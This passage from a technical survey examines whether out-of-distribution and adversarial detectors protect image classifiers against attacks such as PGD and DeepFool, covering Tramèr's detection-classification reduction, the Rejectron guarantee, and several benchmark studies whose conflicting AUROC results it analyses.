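Under PGD with the same budget and number of steps, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 25% on CIFAR-10 and from 75% to 7% on CIFAR-100. Based on these figures and MSP's detection rates, filtering with MSP could have lowered the rate of undetected misclassification on CIFAR-10 from 74.6% to 63.9% at best. On CIFAR-100, it could have lowered the rate from 92.7% by at most 0.06 percentage points.

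Chen and colleagues go too far in taking the low detection rates as a sign that such adversarial examples are closer to in-distribution inputs than to OOD ones. If the attacked pictures had the same distribution as clean ones, every detector would flag about 5% of them. MSP flagged about 1 in 1,700 on CIFAR-100, so its scores for attacked pictures clearly differ from its scores for clean ones. A filter that flags high scores can't use this difference, because attacked pictures get high scores less often than clean ones do.

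The experiment therefore shows that an attack can ruin a classifier's accuracy while common detectors pick up little or nothing. A budget of 1/255 is the smallest change to a pixel value that an ordinary image file can store, so the attack leaves the faintest possible trace in the pixels. The experiment doesn't show how the same detectors perform at 4/255 or 8/255, or against a visible patch, and it covers only one kind of attack.

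### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

The attacks discussed so far were not designed to evade the detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) examines how much rejection can help against the worst attack within a given distance, including attacks designed to evade the detector.

A classifier is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a clean picture $x$ if it correctly labels every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The requirement is weaker for a detector, which here means the classifier and its filter together. A detector must label $x$ correctly without rejecting it, and must either reject or correctly label every other input within $\epsilon$.

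Tramèr shows how to turn any detector $f$ that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ into a classifier $g$ that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given an input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat{x}$. If $f$ returns a label, return that label.
2. If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$, search the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any $x'$ that $f$ accepts, and return the label that $f$ gives to $x'$.
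3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

To see why this works, take a picture $x$ on which $f$ is robust at distance $\epsilon$, and let an attacker move it to some $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$. If $f$ accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search in step 2 is certain to find something, since the clean picture $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $f$ accepts it. The search may return a different input $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

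$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

So $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Since $f$ accepted $x'$, it must have labelled $x'$ correctly. The new classifier is therefore right for any perturbation of size up to $\epsilon/2$, and its failure rate is no higher than the detector's. The same reasoning appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

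For example, Tramèr considers a detector that handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any attack up to 8/255. Such a detector would imply that a classifier exists with 90% accuracy under any attack up to 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input $\hat{x}$ whenever some input within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ to reach $\hat{x}$, and the detector accepts $\hat{x}$ with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to every input within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, including the midpoint between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier was not robust at $\epsilon/2$ on $x$.

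Rejection can thus double the distance at which a system is robust, but this construction rejects every clean picture that lies too close to the decision boundary. Its accuracy on clean pictures therefore falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack. A classifier with 79% accuracy at 4/255 would give a detector that handles 79% of pictures at 8/255 but rejects or mislabels 21% of clean ones, too many for an operator who can lose only 5%.

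### What the reduction implies for published detectors

Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors. Most had reported false positive and miss rates instead of the combined accuracy that the theorem needs, so the paper uses a cautious lower bound:

$$\text{accuracy with rejection} \;\ge\; 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{clean error rate})$$

One detector for CIFAR-10 had a 20% false positive rate, a 5% clean error rate, and a miss rate of at most 19% against attacks of $L_2$ size 4. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives a claimed accuracy of at least 56% against those attacks. By the reduction, a classifier without rejection should be able to reach the same accuracy against attacks of size 2, but the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

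For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The claims for the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues would imply at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. The claims for the detector from *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* would imply at least 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, where the best classifier reached 30%.

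Either these detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or they were less robust than reported. Tramèr considers the second more likely, and later attacks did break several of them. Most of the original tests had used only plain attacks. The reduction makes it doubtful that these detectors stop *every* attack of a given size, but their reported detection rates against plain attacks may still be accurate. For example, a Mahalanobis filter might flag most FGSM images and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

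### Where the reduction stops

The main limitation is computing time. Step 2 searches all the pictures within a given distance for one that the detector accepts. This search is intractable for a neural network, so nobody can run the resulting classifier. A practical robust detector could therefore exist even if no practical classifier of matching robustness does.

Tramèr thinks the reduction's high computing requirements are unlikely to make the published detection claims credible, because robust classifiers seem to lack training data more than computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but is less accurate on new ones. The reduction needs no more data than the detector did. This argument rests on experience with current methods, though, and a new way to use computing power at test time would weaken it.

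Results for certified systems, which have a mathematically proven accuracy under attack, closely fit the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at up to 8/255. Tramèr gives this comparison less weight because unlimited computing power could clearly improve certification.

The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Patches are usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, which violates that inequality, so the theorem doesn't apply to patch attacks such as masked PGD.

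### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a seemingly much more hopeful result, that a learner that can reject inputs makes few undetected errors even when an attacker can replace test inputs with anything.

The guarantee assumes that the $n$ training inputs come from a distribution $P$ and that a fixed rule $f$ gives every training and test input one of two labels. The rule must belong to a known class $C$ of classifiers with a finite VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of points that classifiers in $C$ can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, for example, $d = 2$. The learner must also see the whole batch of $n$ unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to reject.

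The learner first trains a classifier $h$. The attacker then takes a batch $\mathbf{z}$ of ordinary inputs from $P$ and, knowing $h$, $f$ and the learner's code, changes as many as it likes to produce the test batch $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$. The learner looks at $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ and chooses a set $S$ of inputs to accept. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draws from $P$, both of the following are at most $\epsilon^*$, whatever the attacker does:

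- the share of the test batch that the learner accepts and misclassifies, which is the undetected misclassification rate $U$;
- the share of the original batch $\mathbf{z}$ that lies outside $S$.

Here

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n} \log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{\delta}$$

The limit on rejections applies only to ordinary inputs, not to the attacked batch. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that if the test inputs are nothing like the training inputs, no learner can be guaranteed to accept many of them. An attacker who replaces the entire batch can therefore cause the learner to reject all of it, which avoids errors but leaves every input unclassified.

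### How the algorithm chooses what to reject

Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, first trains $h$. It then looks for another classifier $c$ in $C$ that agrees with $h$ on every training input but disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test batch, counting only inputs Rejectron has not yet rejected. If it finds one, the training data can't show which of the two is right about the disputed inputs, so Rejectron rejects them all. It then searches again and stops when no such $c$ remains. Each round removes more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

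The limit on errors holds because the true rule $f$ is in $C$ and agrees with $h$ on the training inputs, where $h$ makes no mistakes. If $h$ were wrong about more than a share $\epsilon$ of the accepted test inputs, $f$ would be a suitable $c$, and Rejectron could not have stopped. The limit on false rejections holds because Rejectron never rejects a training input. New inputs from $P$ resemble the training inputs, and the bounded VC dimension makes it unlikely that a rule that accepts all of the training inputs rejects many of the new ones.

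Access to the whole test batch helps because an attacker who finds a single error can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they took one picture that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 near-copies, changing one pixel by at most four brightness levels. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to reject without using the test batch, misclassified the adversarial copies. A simplified relative of Rejectron trained a second classifier to distinguish training pictures from test pictures and rejected those that clearly belonged to the test batch. Each copy looked like a normal letter, but the second classifier could detect them because the batch contained thousands that were nearly identical. At a suitable threshold, this method made few errors and rejected few ordinary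 letters.

### How large the guarantee is in practice

The bound is useful for simple classes of classifiers. With $d = 10$, 100,000 training inputs and as many test inputs, $\epsilon^*$ is about 6%. With 50,000 inputs, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, it exceeds 100% once $d$ is above about 1,500 and so guarantees nothing. Neural networks for images have millions of weights and VC dimensions far above 1,500. A better proof could not help much in general, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show that for some classes, every learner's errors and false rejections must add up to at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$.

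The assumption that $f$ belongs to $C$ also matters. If the best rule in $C$ is wrong on a share $\eta$ of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and false rejections are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is about 3.5% for $\eta = 1\%$. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) also describes the adversarial version as interesting mainly when a perfect rule exists, because something has to connect the training labels to the test labels.

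### Why both theorems can be true

Tramèr's attacker acts after the designer has fixed the detector, and looks for any input near $x$ that gets past it with a wrong label. Goldwasser and colleagues instead let the learner choose $S$ after the attacker has committed to a batch, so $S$ needs to work only for that batch. Other inputs in $S$ may still have wrong labels, but if an attacker put them into a new batch, the learner would choose a new $S$.

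The two results can't be combined into a robust classifier, because Rejectron's guarantee covers only the inputs in the batch. Tramèr's construction searches around a rejected input and uses the label of any input the detector accepts there, but that input may not be in the batch.

The reduction ties the difficulty of robust detection to that of robust classification at half the distance, but it does not prove that robust detection is impossible. Both may be easy in a simple class with a known perfect rule and plenty of data.

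The OOD filters described earlier match Tramèr's setting because they judge each input separately by a fixed rule, which an attacker can study. The guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't apply to these filters, but it suits systems that can wait for a batch of inputs, such as an explicit-image detector that runs once a day on all user uploads. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) mentions a related approach in which the learner may reject the whole test distribution instead of rejecting individual inputs.

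Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, tried to bring the advantages of access to the unlabelled test batch to neural networks. They note that the method of Goldwasser and colleagues had performed poorly in deep learning against an attack designed for learners that adapt to their test inputs. Their method, which is limited to small perturbations, trains on the test batch and then uses Tramèr's reverse construction to reject inputs close to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 73.9% accuracy with rejection, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result they cite. However, the theorem behind the method may not apply in practice, because the learner may fail to find any classifier that meets its conditions.

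## Experiments with attacks aimed at the classifier alone

Early experiments with plain attacks gave encouraging results. The statistical test that Grosse and colleagues published in 2017, described in the last section, applied to groups of images. In 2018 Lee and colleagues judged single images, using a Mahalanobis detector that they tuned on FGSM images and then tested on other attacks as well. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming, though, has no examples of it to tune on.

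Three later studies run many post-hoc detectors on the same attacked images. In all three, every detector does badly on at least some attacks aimed only at the classifier. But two of the studies report AUROCs almost 50 points apart for one standard case, the energy score under PGD.

### Sixteen detectors and four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues added adversarial attacks to OpenOOD and ran 16 post-hoc detectors on the attacked images. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. They used FGSM, PGD, masked PGD and DeepFool. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet-1K.

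The table gives the success rates of three of these attacks on ImageNet-1K and the AUROC of five detectors:

| | PGD | Masked PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success rate** | 99.97% | 98.48% | 100% |
| Energy | 0.12 | 10.64 | 63.79 |
| ReAct | 4.15 | 20.13 | 62.88 |
| ViM | 5.16 | 24.51 | 59.88 |
| KNN | 55.74 | 48.40 | 58.09 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95 | 89.98 | 49.18 |

MSP had an AUROC of 4.08 under PGD and 60.76 under DeepFool.

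PGD fooled the classifier on nearly every image, so these AUROCs tightly bound the undetected misclassification rate. By the bound given earlier, a filter with an AUROC of 0.12 flags at most 0.13% of attacked images at a 5% false positive rate. At least 99.8% of attacked images are therefore misclassified without being flagged when the energy score is the filter, and at least 95.6% when MSP is. Both filters remove fewer errors than random rejection would.

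A similar bound works at the top of the scale. The detection rate can't exceed 100% at any threshold, and below a 5% false positive rate it can't exceed $D(0.05)$, so

$$D(0.05) \ge \frac{\text{AUROC} - 0.95}{0.05}$$

An AUROC of 99.95 means that the Mahalanobis filter flags at least 99% of the PGD images, which leaves at most about 1% as undetected errors. Another post-hoc filter stops almost none of the errors on the same images.

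The Mahalanobis filter loses this advantage under DeepFool, where its AUROC of 49.18 is no better than guessing. The energy score has a higher AUROC there, 63.79, but that is still weak. An attacker who ignores the detector might use either attack, and none of the five detectors in the table works well against both.

The relative Mahalanobis distance is less reliable than the original on ImageNet-1K. It scored 95.23 under PGD but only 50.99 under masked PGD. Lorenz and colleagues report that only these two detectors had partial success against FGSM, PGD and masked PGD, and conclude that current post-hoc detectors are not ready for real-world use.

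PGD hurt the logit detectors less on the smaller datasets. The energy score had an AUROC of 39.61 on CIFAR-10 and 24.49 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.12 on ImageNet-1K. These tests differ in number of labels, image size, network and budget, so they don't show which of these matters. DeepFool was also easier to detect on CIFAR-10, where MSP reached 86.85 and KNN 85.84. On CIFAR-100, both scored between 63 and 66.

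The energy score performed much better against FGSM than against PGD, with an AUROC of 88.14 on CIFAR-100 and 74.42 on ImageNet-1K. Lorenz and colleagues advise against relying on FGSM because it takes only one step and is less effective than PGD. FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 59% of images, compared with 99.88% for PGD. A researcher who tested only FGSM could have concluded that an energy filter protects a classifier, even though PGD at the same budget reverses the filter's ranking of clean and adversarial images.

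The paper also lists results for ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 labels, and for a different network, Swin-T, on ImageNet-1K. Those two columns are identical, and each has the same values for FGSM and DeepFool. Different networks and datasets would not produce these matches, so the values are almost certainly a copying error and can't count as evidence.

### Detection at different perturbation budgets

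Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, varied the budget on CIFAR-10, which shows how detection changes as an attack gets stronger. They also proposed a detector, likewise called TASTE, that is meant to respond only to changes that matter to the classifier. It computes

$$r(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted label and $p$ is the distribution of the training pictures. The gradient $\nabla f$ gives the changes to the pixels that most affect the prediction, and $\nabla \log p$ gives the changes that would make the picture more typical of the training data. The term $\Delta f$, the sum of the second derivatives of $f$, makes the average of $r$ over the training distribution zero. A shift in the data moves that average only to the extent that it lies along directions to which the classifier is sensitive.

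Nobody knows $p$ for photographs, so Kozyra and Reinert estimate $\nabla \log p$ with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. The detector requires this second network but doesn't require retraining the classifier.

Their CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet-18, and PGD ran for 50 steps. The AUROCs were:

| Attack | Budget | MSP | Energy | KNN | Mahalanobis | TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
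| FGSM | 4/255 | 62.54 | 60.39 | 62.66 | 61.72 | 48.66 |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 60.75 | 60.26 | 63.88 | 63.41 | 49.49 |
| PGD | 2/255 | 58.37 | 55.21 | 58.12 | 59.37 | 43.30 |
| PGD | 4/255 | 36.09 | 35.48 | 44.19 | 51.59 | 50.17 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 13.04 | 13.89 | 32.48 | 58.27 | 75.78 |
| AutoAttack | 2/255 | 50.19 | 48.96 | 52.76 | 54.45 | 47.86 |
| AutoAttack | 4/255 | 28.41 | 28.90 | 38.39 | 50.50 | 65.43 |
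| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 15.57 | 16.75 | 43.41 | 72.07 | 86.09 |

MSP and the energy score get worse at detecting PGD and AutoAttack as the attack budget grows. Their AUROCs start near 50 at 2/255 and fall to between 13 and 17 at 8/255. TASTE improves over the same range, as does the Mahalanobis distance under AutoAttack. When Kozyra and Reinert limited PGD by its $L_2$ length instead, the detectors differed even more. At a length of 1, MSP had an AUROC of 6.0 and TASTE had 86.1. Doubling FGSM's budget hardly changed any of the results.

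At 2/255 no detector in the table exceeds 60. Chen and colleagues showed in their test at 1/255 that small budgets can still do a lot of damage. An attacker can therefore easily evade the detectors that improve with the budget by changing the picture less.

Across the ten attack settings on CIFAR-10, TASTE averaged 61.4, the Mahalanobis distance 58.2, MSP 35.8 and the energy score 35.5. These averages are a poor guide to any particular attack. The energy score's results ranged from 7.7 to 60.4, and a different choice of budgets would have changed its average a lot.

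To use TASTE as a filter, Kozyra and Reinert propose flagging an input when the absolute value of $r$, after a correction for its average on training data, passes a threshold. But they compute their AUROCs by ranking inputs by the signed value of $r$, so these don't directly measure how well the proposed rule works. An AUROC of 43 for the signed values doesn't show whether the two-sided rule is useful.

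### Ordinary OOD inputs and attacks on ImageNet

On ImageNet-1K, Kozyra and Reinert used a ResNet-50 and averaged their results over FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. They also tested the detectors on ordinary OOD pictures, such as house numbers, textures and scenes, enlarged to ImageNet's size. They dropped $\Delta f$ here because it takes too much computation with 1,000 labels. A variant, TASTE-ext, computes the remaining term for every label and adds up the 50 largest and 50 smallest values. The sum over all 1,000 would always be zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

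| Detector | AUROC, attacked images | AUROC, ordinary OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 22.42 | 89.71 |
| MSP | 25.43 | 86.61 |
| ReAct | 30.88 | 92.83 |
| ViM | 37.63 | 94.28 |
| KNN | 60.99 | 91.75 |
| ODIN | 64.75 | 83.56 |
| Mahalanobis | 67.85 | 92.64 |
| TASTE | 74.20 | 68.20 |
| TASTE-ext | 77.41 | 84.85 |
| SCOPED | 78.72 | 47.94 |

A detector's performance on ordinary OOD pictures is clearly a bad guide to its performance on attacks. ViM is the best detector of ordinary OOD pictures (right-hand column) but scores well below chance on attacks (left-hand column). SCOPED, which also relies on a diffusion model, has the highest AUROC on attacks but can't tell ordinary OOD pictures from clean ones. An operator who chose a filter by its score on an ordinary OOD benchmark could easily pick one that flags attacked images less often than clean ones.

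The Mahalanobis distance is the only older detector here that does reasonably well in both columns. Its score of 67.85 on attacks is much lower than the 99.95 that Lorenz and colleagues measured under PGD, but the two numbers don't conflict because 67.85 is an average over different attacks.

The detectors that use a diffusion model also take longer to run than MSP. TASTE-ext needs about 124 milliseconds per image and SCOPED about 157, while MSP needs 6. The Mahalanobis distance is slower than TASTE-ext, at 138 milliseconds.

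### Ten attacks on four networks

The largest of the three benchmarks comes from Gursoy and Mansard, who tested 16 detectors against ten attacks on four ImageNet classifiers. Two of the classifiers, ResNet-50 and RegNet, are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture. The other two, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, are transformers, which split the picture into patches and compare them with one another. All the attacks limited by the $L_\infty$ norm had a budget of 4/255.

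One of the 16 detectors is their own, TriScore. It starts from the idea that an attack may leave any single score looking normal but will find it harder to do so for several at once. It combines three scores:

- The energy score, after subtracting the average logits of clean images.
- A "Boundary-Probe", which estimates how easily the predicted label could change. It takes the margin $m$ by which the largest logit exceeds the average of the next four, and the gradient $g$ of that margin with respect to the features. A small value of $m^2 / \lVert g \rVert^2$ means that a slight change in the features would wipe out the margin.
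- Transform consistency, which compares the probabilities for the picture with those for a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped copy.

TriScore rescales each score by its mean and standard deviation on clean images. It then gives more weight to whichever score is most unusual for the picture at hand. If $r_j$ is the amount by which score $j$ exceeds a high quantile of its values on clean images, or zero if it doesn't, the weight is

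$$w_j = \frac{e^{r_j/0.6}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/0.6}}$$

The other 15 detectors include five that have not come up so far. PRO changes each picture slightly to make its OOD score as low as possible and then uses that lowest score. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient inside the network, and DICE alters the weights of the classifier before it computes a score. CADRef and NCI compare the features with the typical features or weights of each class. The table gives each detector's AUROC averaged over the ten attacks, in order of the average across networks:

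| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriScore | 62.11 | 72.04 | 63.11 | 65.91 |
| PRO | 60.39 | 71.09 | 59.44 | 63.21 |
| GEN | 55.50 | 70.16 | 61.99 | 65.43 |
| Energy | 54.60 | 70.29 | 59.57 | 59.40 |
| MLS | 54.79 | 69.28 | 59.32 | 59.69 |
| MSP | 59.64 | 61.40 | 58.43 | 59.99 |
| ReAct | 56.15 | 62.55 | 58.39 | 61.84 |
| DICE | 53.04 | 61.08 | 59.35 | 65.24 |
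| CADRef | 58.70 | 58.92 | 56.81 | 62.64 |
| ViM | 56.57 | 59.83 | 55.24 | 63.47 |
| SCALE | 56.36 | 62.34 | 59.10 | 56.80 |
| KNN | 57.96 | 58.88 | 54.96 | 59.24 |
| NCI | 55.98 | 53.45 | 54.71 | 61.90 |
| ODIN | 47.83 | 63.92 | 55.94 | 53.95 |
| ASH | 55.68 | 52.16 | 51.13 | 52.11 |
| GradNorm | 51.51 | 47.04 | 53.13 | 48.55 |

TriScore has the highest average on every network, but by narrow margins. On Swin-T it leads GEN by less than half a point. Resampling the test images showed that this lead is probably not due to chance, but it is too small to matter in practice to an operator. Part of the gain also comes simply from combining detectors. When Gursoy and Mansard ranked images by GEN, KNN and MSP and merged the three rankings, they averaged 66.8 across the four networks, one point above TriScore. On ResNet-50, the Boundary-Probe alone did better than the full combination.

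The comparison omits the Mahalanobis distance. This is a serious gap because, in the study by Lorenz and colleagues, that detector performed best against PGD and its performance fell the most when the attack changed to DeepFool.

The next table gives the highest AUROC that any of the 16 detectors reached for each attack and network, because averages over attacks can hide a detector that works well against one of them. APGD-CE is the part of AutoAttack that raises the cross-entropy. The 100-step version of PGD runs through a wrapper for BPDA, a technique that substitutes a smooth function wherever a model has no useful gradient.

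| Attack | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.52 | 73.26 | 67.66 | 74.03 |
| BIM | 58.76 | 75.81 | 65.07 | 70.70 |
| PGD | 61.61 | 70.57 | 59.72 | 62.87 |
| PGD with BPDA, 100 steps | 59.25 | 73.76 | 62.29 | 67.20 |
| APGD-CE | 63.65 | 75.36 | 64.77 | 69.87 |
| AutoAttack | 63.58 | 75.36 | 64.74 | 69.89 |
| Square | 64.47 | 71.60 | 69.69 | 72.54 |
| Masked PGD | 61.40 | 72.39 | 74.07 | 73.99 |
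| C&W | 62.20 | 66.67 | 54.00 | 58.01 |
| DeepFool | 63.55 | 66.85 | 54.03 | 58.28 |

None of the 640 combinations of attack, network and detector reached an AUROC of 76. The two attacks that look for a small $L_2$ change, C&W and DeepFool, are the hardest to detect on three of the four networks. On ViT-B/16, no detector does much better than guessing against them. The best detector varies with the network and attack. For example, DICE is best on Swin-T under FGSM and Square, while GradNorm, the worst on average, is best on ResNet-50 under C&W.

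As in the TASTE experiments, performance on ordinary OOD detection carried over poorly to attacked pictures. When Gursoy and Mansard replaced ordinary OOD pictures with attacked ones, AUROC averaged over the four networks fell by 26 to 28 points for CADRef, ViM and KNN, and by about 17 for TriScore.

### Results at a 5% false positive rate

Gursoy and Mansard also report two results at a fixed threshold, which are closer to what an operator needs. First, they pooled the images from all ten attacks and measured how many each score flags at a 5% false positive rate. Second, they measured the undetected misclassification rate under PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 4/255, using 2,000 images per network. They used this second result as the baseline for their tests of attacks that also target the detector.

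| | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled attacks flagged by TriScore | 13.2% | 10.5% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Pooled attacks flagged by its energy score alone | 7.4% | 16.9% | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| Pooled attacks flagged by its Boundary-Probe alone | 8.8% | 12.9% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| Undetected misclassification with TriScore, 40-step PGD | 77.0% | 44.7% | 33.2% | 16.3% |

The pooled detection rates are very low for a detector with AUROCs between 62 and 72. Random rejection would flag 5% of the images. A filter can only remove errors on images it flags, so TriScore lowers the misclassification rate on the pooled images by at most 13 percentage points on ResNet-50 and by less than 7 on the two transformers.

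Gursoy and Mansard describe TriScore's detection rate as comparable to its best single component's. That is true on ResNet-50, but on RegNet the energy score alone flags 16.9% of the attacks and TriScore only 10.5%, even though TriScore has the higher AUROC. TriScore's advantage is mostly at looser thresholds.

The results in the bottom row are much better for some networks. On Swin-T, only 16.3% of the 2,000 attacked images end as undetected errors, compared with about 19% that the network mislabels with no attack and no filter. On ResNet-50, the filter misses more than three quarters of the attacked images. The share of undetected errors therefore varies widely between networks, even with the same plain attack, budget and detector.

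These PGD results are hard to reconcile with the rest of the benchmark. Gursoy and Mansard don't give the misclassification rate for this attack, but it must be close to 100%. Even when the same attack also had to lower TriScore's output, which is harder, it fooled the classifier on at least 99.7% of the images the classifier had labelled correctly. TriScore must therefore have flagged about 84% of the PGD images on Swin-T. A detection rate of 84% at a 5% false positive rate requires an AUROC of at least 79, by the bound used above for the energy score. But TriScore's AUROC in the main benchmark is 62.87 under PGD on Swin-T, and 67.20 under the 100-step version. The network, detector and budget are the same, so the PGD images in the benchmark must differ in some other important way from those in the 40-step test.

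### Why two studies disagree about PGD

The benchmark also conflicts with the results of Lorenz and colleagues. On ResNet-50 under PGD at 4/255, they report an AUROC of 0.12 for the energy score, while Gursoy and Mansard report 49.37. The first result implies that an energy filter flags almost no attacked images, and the second that it ranks them about as well as chance.

Both studies ran the detectors in OpenOOD and took PGD from Foolbox, a library of attacks. A comparison across four attacks narrows down where they part ways. In each pair of columns, the AUROC from Lorenz and colleagues comes first and the one from Gursoy and Mansard second:

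| Attack on ResNet-50 | Energy, Lorenz | Energy, Gursoy | ViM, Lorenz | ViM, Gursoy | KNN, Lorenz | KNN, Gursoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.42 | 73.49 | 71.31 | 68.05 | 68.43 | 63.19 |
| DeepFool | 63.79 | 60.95 | 59.88 | 58.56 | 58.09 | 55.26 |
| PGD | 0.12 | 49.37 | 5.16 | 53.66 | 55.74 | 57.19 |
| Masked PGD | 10.64 | 52.61 | 24.51 | 54.59 | 48.40 | 56.31 |

The two studies' scores for all three detectors are within six points of each other under FGSM and DeepFool. KNN, which doesn't use the logits, also scores about the same in both studies under PGD. The scores differ widely only for the two detectors that use logits, and only under the two attacks that keep raising the loss after the label has changed. A difference in the detectors' code is therefore an unlikely cause, since it would probably affect the FGSM and DeepFool scores too.

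Different classifier weights are also unlikely. The ResNet-50 that Lorenz and colleagues attacked has an accuracy of 76.19%. Gursoy and Mansard's ResNet-50 labelled 1,512 of their 2,000 test images correctly, or 75.6%. The difference is well within sampling error, so the two networks may well be the same.

The number of steps could matter more, because a short run of PGD ends closer to the decision boundary. Gursoy and Mansard say only that they used the default settings for PGD, and Lorenz and colleagues don't give the number of steps in their main text. But the benchmark also includes PGD with 100 steps at the same budget, and there the energy score still has an AUROC of 43.71, compared with 44.33 for BIM. More steps lower the AUROC a little, but nowhere near to 0.12. For masked PGD, Gursoy and Mansard list 40 steps, a step size of 0.01 and the same kind of patch that Lorenz and colleagues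 used, yet the results still differ by 42 points.

Failed attacks could have raised Gursoy and Mansard's AUROC if they kept them in the test set, which they don't specify. In the study by Lorenz and colleagues, 99.97% of PGD attacks succeeded, so the treatment of failures can't have affected their figure. The formula for a mixture of successful and failed attacks shows how many would have had to fail to produce Gursoy and Mansard's AUROC of 49.37. If successful attacks have an AUROC of 0.12, as Lorenz and colleagues found, and failed attacks look like clean images, with an AUROC of 50, only about 1% of all attacks would have succeeded. If the failed attacks looked as unusual as FGSM images, about a third of all attacks would have succeeded. Either success rate would be surprisingly low for PGD at 4/255 against an ordinary network.

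The benchmark's results suggest that APGD-CE probably fooled the classifiers on nearly every image. AutoAttack begins with APGD-CE and uses its other attacks only on images that are still correctly labelled. If APGD-CE had failed often, the AutoAttack images would include many from the other attacks, and the two rows of results would differ. They agree to within 0.3 points for all 16 detectors on all four networks.

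The remaining possible explanation, which neither paper examines, is that the perturbation was weakened between the attack and the detector. The benchmark's detectors read the attacked images through OpenOOD's data loaders, as they would any other dataset. If storing, resizing or cropping the images removed part of the perturbation, the logits of a successfully attacked image could look much more like those of a clean one by the time it reached the detector. This would also explain why the separate 40-step test gives such different results on Swin-T, provided that test fed the attacked images straight to the detector. However, the same loss should have affected the FGSM images, and the two studies agree on those.

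Kozyra and Reinert's results are closer to those of Lorenz and colleagues. Using a standard set of ResNet-50 weights, they found that the energy score's AUROC averaged 22.42 across FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, compared with 57.56 for the same attacks in Gursoy and Mansard's benchmark. The budgets may differ, so the comparison is inexact, but the CIFAR-10 experiments also show the energy score's AUROC falling far below 50 as PGD gets stronger. On balance, the evidence suggests that PGD at full strength makes energy and MSP filters worse than random rejection. It is safer to treat the AUROCs near 50 in the larger benchmark as specific to its images than as a measure of how these filters perform against PGD in general.

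ODIN's results show a similar spread. On ResNet-50 under PGD, its AUROC is 0.91 according to Lorenz and colleagues and 40.43 according to Gursoy and Mansard, while Kozyra and Reinert give it an average of 64.75. Kozyra and Reinert took most of their detectors from another library, pytorch-ood, and ODIN depends on a temperature and a step size that can differ between implementations. These differences may contribute to the spread, since detectors with the same name may behave quite differently even under the same attack.

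Gursoy and Mansard could settle much of this by reporting how often each classifier mislabels the benchmark images exactly as the detectors load them. That would show whether the attacks still work once the images are loaded.

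## Why the type of attack changes the detector's score

On one ImageNet classifier, Lorenz and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly every PGD image but did no better than guessing on DeepFool images. The energy score did far worse on PGD than on DeepFool. A likely reason is that DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps.

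### One image, two attacks

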